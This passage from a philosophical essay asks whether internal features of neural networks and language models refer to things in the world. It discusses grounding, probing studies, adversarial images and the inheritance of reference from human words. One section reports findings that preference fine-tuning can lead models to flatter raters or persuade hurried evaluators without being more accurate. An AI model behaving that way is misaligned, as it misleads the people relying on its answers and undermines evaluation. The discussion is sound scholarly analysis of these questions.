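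In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea starts with a task that evolution or learning has made a system perform reliably. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains the system's success. The water feature's correlation with water directly explains why the network labels pictures correctly. The feature also correlates with certain pixel patterns, but that correlation helps explain the network's success only because the patterns correlate with water. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy may remain. If "water" and "H2O" explain the network's success equally well, the theory does not determine which one the feature represents.

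Shea's approach can also fix a problem with the anchoring account, which implied that a snout neuron refers to dogs because it was corrected using the label "dog". Imagine a network that prints "stop sign" only when a red feature and an octagon feature are both active. A fire engine activates only the red feature, so the network correctly prints nothing. If the red feature represented stop signs, its activity here would be an error, yet the output is still correct. The network works because one feature responds to red things and the other to octagonal things, so the red feature represents red. In a real network, thousands of features may affect one output, which makes it much harder to say what each contributes.

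### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from the meanings people give them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about the vectors inside a language model. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, who start with outputs, they start with internal states and derive the meaning of the outputs from them. Their argument therefore applies directly to features, provided that the features are among the states that training has shaped.

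They distinguish several things that researchers call grounding. One kind connects representations to each other, such as the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, without settling what either is about. The relevant kind here is referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

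The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, gives two conditions for referential grounding:

1. **Carried information.** The internal state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to something in the world.
2. **Selection.** A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the first condition as the easier one, because information can reach a language model through the people who wrote its training texts. For the second, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text, but a state represents something outside language only if its success depends on how things are outside language.

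They find such a standard in fine-tuning. Developers commonly ask people to compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy, then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. On this argument, if the raters prefer true answers, training selects internal states that help produce true answers by carrying information about the world. The model need not always be accurate, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also holds that training meets the selection condition, and makes the claim about activations themselves.

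Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed their argument since their 2023 preprint, which relied on fine-tuning and on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given some colour names with their numerical codes can supply codes for other colours, and whether these are right depends on the colours. They discussed models of board games mainly in a footnote, and allowed that learning might be enough without selection. Their 2025 revision treats training as a form of selection and gives a separate argument for prediction alone. In a 2026 blog post, they still call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and prediction a more tentative one.

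Neither condition solves the qua problem, because a state that carries information about water also carries information about liquids. In the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière call it misguided to worry about exactly determinate content, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations. This is reasonable if the question is whether features refer to anything outside language, but a researcher deciding between the labels "water" and "clear liquid" still needs some way to choose.

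### Does fine-tuning select for truth or for approval?

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The training algorithm has no other access to the facts. In direct preference optimisation, a common method that Coelho Mollo and Millière use as their example, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* is how much the log probability of the preferred answer has risen since fine-tuning began, and *b* is the same for the rejected answer. β is a constant, and σ converts a number into a probability. The formula takes into account which answer the rater preferred, but not which was true.

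Suppose raters try to choose the true answer in 1,000 comparisons but hold a false belief in 50 of them. A model that always favours the truth agrees with the raters 950 times, and one that always favours their beliefs agrees 1,000 times. If the network can tell the truth from the raters' beliefs, training pushes it towards the beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that after pre-training, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world.

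There is evidence that people do sometimes approve of false answers. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered their views to a correct one. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on human feedback made models better at persuading evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the more general objection that, because people can freely alter both the training texts and the ratings, nothing guarantees that a model keeps a representational relation to the world. Requiring such a guarantee seems too demanding. A mischievous parent could teach a child the wrong word for water, but a child with honest parents can still learn the right one. On a historical theory, reference depends on how people actually chose the ratings.

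A better defence of Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguishes the selection process from what it selects. Evolution favoured toads that left more offspring, yet the toad's visual state represents something worm-like, not future offspring. Approval could play the same role in fine-tuning as reproduction does in evolution. A feature's function would then be whatever it did that led raters to approve. Raters approve of the output "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" because they know it is true, and people know this because they have boiled water on mountains. If a feature helped produce that output by carrying information about water, then facts about water are part of the reason raters approved.

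This defence doesn't work where raters share a misconception, because the explanation for their approval then stops at their beliefs. The fine-tuning argument therefore supports reference to the world only on topics where the raters' beliefs depend on the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related concession in a footnote, limiting the claim to domains in which fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

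Grindrod raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states mean anything. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex are simple but still represent edges.

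The reply is convincing for models as a whole, but it is harder to apply to individual features. Many features form early in pre-training, so fine-tuning would have to give a function to features that already exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that helpful states persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. But a feature that has no effect on the rated answers may also persist, because the algorithm neither strengthens nor weakens it. To show that fine-tuning selected the water feature, we would need evidence that it would have changed the feature if the feature had carried different information.

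### What prediction selects in a board game

The argument from prediction starts with the fact that people can describe the same situation in many ways. A network that tracks the situation can therefore predict their words with less machinery than one that memorises the descriptions. Such tracking should be easiest to observe in a game with fixed rules.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, such as "E3", from 20 million games. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

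To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the model had random weights. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. If the model used this information, its predicted moves should have become the legal ones on the new board. Its predictions differed from those by an average of 2.68 moves without the change and 0.12 with it.

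Nanda and colleagues (2023) discovered that the labels had been slightly wrong. Simple probes for a "black" direction and a "white" direction were wrong about more than a fifth of the squares. Probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, were right more than 99% of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that changing a square from "yours" to "mine" along these directions altered the model's predictions as the rules require. "Black" and "mine" pick out the same discs on every other turn, so a researcher who examined only those turns could not have told which label was better. The experiment could answer this question about kinds because the data also included turns on which the two labels pick out different discs.

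Researchers have found similar results in other models. Karvonen (2024) trained a model on the moves of chess games, and simple probes could read about 99% of the squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello study with seven language models and found that all seven learned the layout of the board.

Some candidates are harder to separate. Different Othello positions can allow exactly the same next moves, and a model that predicts only legal moves gains little by distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to reconstruct boards and found that it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. So successful prediction may sometimes depend on which moves are legal, not on the full position.

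It is also unclear what a feature would refer to, since the 20 million games had no physical boards or discs. The 2023 preprint answers that a game has its own "world" of pieces and positions, which is not part of language. A direction labeled "mine" could then be about the state of a game. But Putnam could count only contact with the generating program's record of the board as contact with a sample. The experiments give good evidence that Othello-GPT has states whose correctness depends on something outside the list of moves. They are weaker evidence about reference to substances such as water, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to have this effect only in limited domains.

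### Would a camera or a body help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to refer to water. It isn't necessary if fine-tuning or prediction can give a text-only model the right kind of history. To show that it isn't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's pictures come from real scenes, so its states carry information about the world, but it succeeds whenever it pairs the right picture with the right caption. In the 2023 preprint, they said that such models fail to refer. In the revision, they only doubt that such models refer, perhaps because their own argument about prediction makes a firm denial harder to defend. If predicting moves can select for tracking a board, it isn't obvious why matching captions couldn't select for tracking what the pictures show.

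The robot system SayCan uses a language model to break an instruction into steps, which a separate controller carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its body adds nothing to what the model's features refer to. In newer systems that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their blog post, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, training connects images, language and movement in one network. If the robot has to pour water, a feature that confuses water with varnish can cause the action to fail. The outcome then corrects the network without relying on anyone's belief about what the picture shows. But a robot that only ever pours clear liquids would do equally well with a feature for clear liquids, so a body can help determine how far back in the causal chain a feature's referent lies without determining what kind of thing it is.

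### Wrong about stop signs, or right about something else?

In the last chapter of their book, Cappelen and Dever describe a network that blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Engineers trained it on one pile of photographs with stop signs and another without. The network computes its answer from pixel values, so a very complicated property of the photographs, which Cappelen and Dever call S, actually makes it blink. S may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Most photographs in the first pile have S, and most in the second do not.

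Adversarial images pull S and stop signs apart. By changing a photograph so slightly that people can't see the difference, researchers can make a network misclassify it. A simplified calculation, based on an explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of average size 0.01. If we shift every pixel by 0.004 in the direction of its weight, the total changes by

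150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

No pixel changes noticeably, but all the small changes add up, and 6 may be more than enough to switch the unit on.

Cappelen and Dever point out that calling the result a *misclassification* assumes that the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, the altered photograph has S and the network is right. They use the example against people who want to treat a network's outputs as reliable evidence, like the readings of an instrument, without attributing any content to those outputs. They argue that we can't say what the network is reliable about until we know what it detects. They also doubt that training gives us reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in new photographs.

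That doubt is too strong, because engineers routinely test networks on photographs kept out of training, and many networks do well. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found more direct evidence. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that one network would misclassify them, labeled each with the mistaken category, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Most of the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The invisible patterns must therefore correlate with the real categories well beyond the original training set.

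This correlation matters for deciding whether the network is wrong. On the simplest causal theory, the stop-sign detector refers to S, and adversarial images never fool it. On Shea's theory, S explains the network's success only because photographs with S usually show stop signs, so the network represents stop signs and the altered photograph causes an error. Neander's point about means and ends gives the same result if training favoured responding to S as a way of responding to stop signs. Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights may respond to different structural properties. The simplest causal theory would then give their detectors different referents, while Shea could say that both detect stop signs in different ways.

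The verdict is less clear for a hidden feature, because its task may be narrower than the network's. Suppose that an invisible change to a photograph of a desert makes the water feature active. If the feature helped during training by tracking water, it now misrepresents the desert. But it may have helped by tracking a faint texture that real photographs of water contain and people can't see. If the change added that texture, the feature is correct and the label "water" is wrong. The mistake then occurs in the later layers, which treat the texture as a sign of water. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need to find out what the feature contributed on training pictures that contained water or the texture but not both. If there were no such pictures, the history of training does not settle whether the feature refers to water or to the texture.

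## Can a feature in a text-trained model inherit its referent from human words?

People already use "water" for the liquid, not for photographs of it or for everything that looks wet. If a feature could inherit the referent of a human word, as a new speaker inherits the referent of a name, its own causal history would not have to distinguish water from those alternatives. This would matter most for a model trained only on text, because its causal connection to water runs almost entirely through what people have written. But most philosophers who discuss this kind of inheritance have asked about the words a model outputs, so the claim that features also inherit referents needs a further argument.

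### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns, from patterns in the messages, to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply that this is a great idea. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't help.

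Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between linguistic form and what speakers use it to communicate, and they conclude that no system can learn this relation from form alone. Today's language models can say a good deal about bears and sticks, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what a system can learn to do from a very large body of text. But its philosophical point doesn't depend on the prediction that the octopus would fail, because the octopus could give excellent advice without ever having encountered a coconut.

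Bender and Koller's octopus story is about what the octopus knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that Bender and Koller did not directly ask whether such a system's messages could mean anything. The two questions can have different answers. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

### Texts with a history

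Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a contrast from Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to crawl through the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they haven't said anything about anyone. A friend, Luke, texts the same words. All he knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's message is still a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

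Suppose a language model trains on the same article and prints the same sentence. Luke has no knowledge or experience of Peano, but his word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him. So a lack of knowledge and experience doesn't by itself make the model like the ants. The model's training text has the same history, whether or not the model has access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the model's word refers depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They do not claim to have proved that the word refers. In their last example, a man called Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a text screen. He gradually learns to write messages, including the one about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano.

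Izzy's case is good evidence that reference does not require perceiving anything but text. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we naturally assume that Izzy means to use words as his correspondents do. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention, of a kind a small child could have, to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a language model can have even that intention.

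### Two objections to the appeal to history

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not explain its reference. The argument relies on the theory that to explain why one thing happened *rather than* another, we have to cite something that made the difference. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because nobody on Earth ever came across XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen.

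Even if ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who call pure H2O "water" and never call pure oxygen that, chemists' own use of the word varies. They also ask for a glass of tap water, and in the laboratory ordinary water will do for a warm bath but not for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag concludes that history would have to include some account of which uses speakers defer to, which a bare causal chain does not provide.

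The oxygen example is a form of the qua problem. It shows that history alone could not have given "water" its referent in the first place, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that a model inherits that referent. The people who wrote the training texts had already settled, by whatever means, that "water" is a word for the liquid and not for one of its elements, so a model that takes over their word does not have to settle this again. Ostertag's other point is harder to answer, because on Kripke's account passing a name on also requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but doubts that either condition holds.

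Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism more generally. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds. In their view words never refer. People do, and a word is more like an instruction to the mind's conceptual systems. They raise several difficulties:

- **Scope.** The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" leads back to. A word like "here" needs a speaker who is somewhere.
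- **Tokens.** Models process pieces of text that may not be words. GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody ever used "lessness" to refer to anything.
- **Mental states.** Even if outside facts settle what a word refers to, something in the speaker's mind has to make those facts the relevant ones. A language model has no such mental states.

The objection about scope succeeds, though Kripke and Putnam also exempted some words from their accounts. The objection about tokens matters little for printed words, since a printer that works letter by letter still produces words. The objection about mental states would be decisive if every new use of a word needed its own speaker with the right state of mind. If the writers' states of mind are enough, the model can inherit the referents of their words.

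Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, which becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that this would have no philosophical importance. But if the Wikipedia model's outputs are meaningful and the ant model's are not, the difference is in their histories, which supports the externalist. Baggio and Murphy prefer to say that a model's text is *about* electrons without anything in it referring to electrons. They mean that the text has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This weaker relation would be enough for us to check a model's biography of Peano for errors.

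### Can design replace the intention?

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that names in their outputs refer anyway. He distinguishes fixing a name's referent from passing the name on. A model trained on text cannot point at a baby and name it, but it only needs to pick up names whose referents people have already fixed.

Koch then argues that speakers do not need Kripke's intention every time they use a name. People mostly use familiar names automatically, without forming any intention about their reference. Once a speaker has acquired a name, it is enough that they do not intend to use it differently. Acquiring the name, however, requires something that connects the speaker's future uses to other people's past ones. An intention makes this connection in people, and Koch argues that the design makes it in language models,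 because engineers build them to apply words just as the training texts do. They could have designed a model to depart from human usage, but they did not.

Koch adapts the accounts of Evans and Devitt in a similar way. He substitutes the model's stored statistics about the words that occur around a name for the beliefs a speaker associates with it. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training texts associated with it.

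Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models apply words in "just the same way" as people. Models learn by adjusting vectors, which is not obviously how children learn, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that two very different mechanisms can continue the same practice, and that someone who can't apologise or recognise Obama can still refer to him. Koch's answer seems right. Training checks only whether the model predicted the next word, not what a name refers to, but nobody checks what the names Luke uses refer to either.

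Green proposes a simpler route to reference, which doesn't require speakers to know what their words mean. A person who knows some Swahili grammar can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, which means uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore have the usual meanings.

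Koch replies that a phatic act requires the intention to produce words of that language. He adds that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to be called that, he has not referred to them. Green could answer that a model's "Obama", unlike an invented sound, comes from a language's vocabulary. But the model's "Obama" is presumably a word of English, and not a chance resemblance to one, because it came from English texts. If so, Green's account needs the causal link it was meant to avoid.

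*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that there is no such chain, because training uses texts only as data about sequences of words. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses them in the same way and can ignore what Kant was talking about. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is at best a summary of public documents. The comparison with counting words is also imperfect, because which words follow "Peano" depends heavily on what people know about Peano, while the frequency of "and" hardly depends on Kant's subject. The paper instead bases reference on the designers' intention. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees displays a truth because someone designed it to. Similarly, a bank's automatic e-mail to "Samuel" can refer to the father and not the son of that name, although no employee had either in mind.

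Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject all these substitutes. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Pepp rejects the first premise, at least for the meaning that words have simply by belonging to a language. Photocopies support Pepp's view. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier, the words on the copy still mean what they meant on the page, though nobody intended to copy it.

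### New names

The photocopier example comes from Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They ask how far we can treat a language model like a library, as a technology that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. On this view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from words that people wrote.

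Lederman and Mahowald think that even a completely new sentence from a modern language model has a derivative meaning, because the way the model arranges words depends on its training text. It produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and it would have produced gibberish if trained on gibberish. By contrast, a program that copied single words at random might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have its usual meaning, but they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because its arrangement is an accident.

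New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes the picture's parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, since they did not exist.

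If the new names have derivative reference, it must come from some human intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources besides the training texts and give a reason to doubt each.

| Whose intention? | How it might help | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers | Their feedback aligns the model's words with human goals | A model without this feedback could probably coin names too |
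| Developers | They mean its words to refer, as a thermometer's maker means its readings to | Another team could build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences |
| The person who writes the prompt | They mean the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | A random process could produce the same prompt |
| The reader | They gain knowledge by interpreting the name | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain would be using an English word |

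They consider the reader the most promising of the four. The alternative is to give up bibliotechnism and say that the model itself has intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious. A model could then introduce a name much as a person does, but this account depends on a controversial theory of the mind.

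Internal features could provide another answer to the first example. A model that writes about Robespierre under a new name presumably relies on internal states it formed from texts containing the old name. If those states refer to Robespierre, they could give "Marion Starlight" its referent, and the chain would run from a human word to a feature and then to a new word. Researchers could look for a Robespierre feature, replace it with one for Danton while the model writes, and see whether Marion Starlight's biography changes to match. This answer wouldn't help with the picture, for which the model had no older name, and it helps with Robespierre only if a feature can inherit a referent.

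### From a printed word to an internal state

The arguments about printed words do not apply directly to features. A photocopied "water" keeps its referent because it is another instance of the same English word, but a direction in activation space is not an instance of that word.

The change in Luke's brain when he reads about Peano is a better precedent. It lets him think about Peano later, perhaps even after he has forgotten the name. If his word refers to Peano, the thought it expresses presumably does too. So an internal state can apparently get its referent from a word without being a word. But Luke's state is connected to the name, since he formed it on reading the name and it guides how he uses the name afterwards.

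A causal theorist could set three similar conditions for a feature to inherit a word's referent. First, people's uses of the word must have helped to form the feature. Second, the feature must help the model process or produce the word. Third, training would have corrected the feature if it had made the model use the word differently from people. This third condition applies Koch's idea of continuity by design to one part of a network. None of the conditions requires a speaker, but anyone who thinks Koch's argument fails for outputs will think they fail for features too. The conditions fit some features much better than others.

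### A feature for one token

Some features respond to a single token. Suppose one is active exactly when the token "water" occurs. The chain is then almost as direct as it is for a printed word, because each activation has an occurrence of "water" among its causes, and behind that a writer who used the word. The difficulty is that the feature might refer to the *word* instead of the liquid. If we treat its activity as a report that its referent has come up, the two candidates call for different responses:

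| Passage | If it refers to the word | If it refers to the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" | Active | Active |
| "'Water' has five letters" | Active | Inactive |
| "They swam across the lake" | Inactive | Active |

A strict single-token feature matches the middle column in every row. If it referred to the liquid, it would be wrong about every lake that a writer described without the word "water". A simpler account is that it detects the word and later layers determine what the passage is about. The word can be a link in the causal chain from the liquid to the feature without passing its referent on to the feature.

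The case for inheritance is stronger when a feature responds to more than a word's spelling. "Kiwi", for example, can mean a fruit or a bird. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, Coenen and colleagues found in 2019 that the language model BERT gives an ambiguous word different internal vectors in different contexts, and that these vectors cluster by sense. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to argue that a printed word's sense can be settled without a speaker's intention. The finding also means that a feature active only on the bird sense of "kiwi" follows only one of the two human practices with the word. A feature for the token "lessness" would have no such practice to inherit from, while a feature for every occurrence of "Aristotle" would inherit from two, as Green's example of the philosopher and the shipping magnate suggests.

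### A feature that several languages share

Other features are active for the same subject in different languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language.

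They also measured how many features a paragraph and its translation share, dividing the number active on both by the number active on at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and the output were more specific to one language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues averaged a model's activations for one concept over several languages and inserted the result into a translation task. The model translated the concept better with this average than with activations from a single language.

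No single word connects a water feature shared across languages to water. Some of its activations trace back through "water" to English speakers, others through "eau" to French speakers or "水" to Chinese speakers. These causal chains all lead to the same liquid but have no spelling in common, so it is no longer plausible that the feature refers to a word.

A feature shared across languages can still track something linguistic, though. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports shared features for grammatical number, gender and tense in two models with 8 billion weights each. Removing those features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance across languages. A feature for the plural doesn't depend on any one language, but it still tracks a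 fact about sentences.

Corresponding words in different languages may also differ slightly in what they apply to. Japanese speakers normally call hot water *yu* and use *mizu* only for water that isn't hot. A feature that is active on both "water" and *mizu* is therefore involved in two naming practices, only one of which applies its word to the water in a hot bath. One could say that the feature refers partially to what each word refers to, or follow Evans and look for the dominant source, which may often be English. Lindsey and colleagues found that shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while output in other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. If the feature refers to whatever the English word refers to, an English label has an advantage over a Japanese one.

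### A feature that text and images share

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder used to find the feature was trained only on activations from text. The model itself had also been trained on images, so two kinds of causal chain may connect the feature to the bridge, one through writers who named the bridge and one through photographs of it. This makes the feature a strong candidate for referring to the bridge, but it doesn't show whether text alone could have given it that referent.

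An earlier experiment comes closer to testing this. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues connected a language model trained only on text to an image-processing network, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The single layer connecting them was the only part trained on captioned pictures. Inside the language model, they found neurons that responded to particular things in a picture and raised the probability of the corresponding words. Those neurons had acquired their role before the model received any image.

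The connecting layer may have learned to produce whatever activations would lead the model to print the right caption. It could have done this just as well if the neurons merely promoted certain words, so its success doesn't establish that human words had already given the neurons referents, which the pictures then matched. The experiment shows that a vehicle formed by text can work with images, but the layer's training on captions may be what connects that vehicle to the things in the pictures.

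In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on four models that represent pictures and text in one space. Most of the features were active mainly on pictures or mainly on text. So a researcher who labels a feature "water" after looking only at text examples can't assume that the label also describes its behaviour on photographs.

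### A feature without a word

Finnish has no word for "the" or "a", and people who grew up speaking it sometimes leave these words out when they write English. A model could have a feature that is active on texts by such writers and helps it predict where the next article will be missing. The writers' first language would be among the causes of this feature even if they never mentioned Finland or Finnish, and even though there is no ordinary English word for what the texts have in common.

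This case has no equivalent of Kripke's chain, because no writer passed on a word for the trait. The texts are evidence of the trait, as a footprint is evidence of an animal. If the feature refers to anything, it must do so because of how training selected it. That brings back the qua problem, since the feature might stand for Finnish speakers, for speakers of any language without articles, or for the missing articles themselves. A researcher can label the feature "native Finnish speaker", but those words get their referents from the researcher's language, so the label doesn't explain how the feature got its own.

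A feature might also group things that people name separately, such as bus stops, lobbies and queues. Each of those words has a causal chain, but no chain leads to the whole group. Similarly, no older word covered the migrating birds, hospital patients and weather in Cappelen and Dever's example. A person could introduce a new term for the group by describing it, as Leverrier did with Neptune, but a feature has no description of itself that could fix its referent this way. Interpretationism would not help, because it attributes intentions to the model as a whole. Those intentions would explain what the names coined by the model refer to, not what its individual features refer to.

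### Inheriting a whole profile

So far, inheritance has meant that one vehicle takes over one referent. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, considers this too simple, even for people. When two people hear "Paris", one may think of the Louvre and the other of a childhood trip. They can still talk about the same city because each can describe it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile.

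Rhee proposes that people's dealings with Paris leave patterns in what they write, and that training turns these patterns into relations among a model's weights and activations. The context then determines which of these relations become active. The model needs those that connect Paris with museums to complete "The Louvre is located in", and those that connect it with France to complete "Paris is the capital of". Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language, and describes the evidence from interpretability research as indirect.

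Profiles fill a gap in the causal accounts, which explain how a word is connected to a city but not how a model uses that connection. Rhee uses profiles to extend the causal account, not to replace it. If a name referred to whatever best fits its profile, Rhee's account would become a form of descriptivism and would face Kripke's objections. But the extension adds nothing to what Koch and his critics say about what makes the causal chain preserve reference.

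Rhee also holds that a profile becomes stable only if a relation recurs many times in varied contexts. On that account, a name that occurs once in the training data would leave little or no profile. But Luke needed to read "Peano" only once, and if reference passes along a chain, a single document could in principle be enough for a model too, provided it left some lasting trace.

The consequences for feature labels are more serious because, according to Rhee, a profile has to be spread over many neurons or coordinates in a model. A feature that is active on French museums might then be part of the profiles for Paris, the Louvre and Monet. The whole pattern for Paris could refer to the city while the feature, like one syllable of the city's name, referred to nothing by itself.

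## Can a network's internal structure fix reference without history?

Rhee's profiles help explain how a model uses a name once history has already fixed what the name refers to. A more ambitious view is that relations inside the network fix reference. Perhaps a feature refers to water because its relations to the features for ice, rivers and thirst match water's relations to ice, rivers and thirst. If so, researchers could work out the referent from the trained network, without tracing the feature back to its training data.

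### Conceptual roles

According to conceptual-role semantics, a concept's meaning depends on how it interacts with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. One of their examples is a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so nobody learns the concept by surveying everything it applies to. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it to have a letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

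Piantadosi and Hill conclude that to find out what a network's internal states mean, we have to examine how they relate to each other. They think a model can learn these relations from text because the people who wrote the text already had them, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements.

This claim is about internal states, so it applies to features more directly than the arguments about printed words did. A feature's role would include what activates it and how it affects later features and the output. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as only one optional part of such a role, but they write that having the right relations "allows you to determine the reference".

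One of their own examples suggests otherwise. They say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for true and false. Suppose that a network combines two internal states, A and B, as follows:

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A | B | B |
| B | A | B |
| B | B | B |

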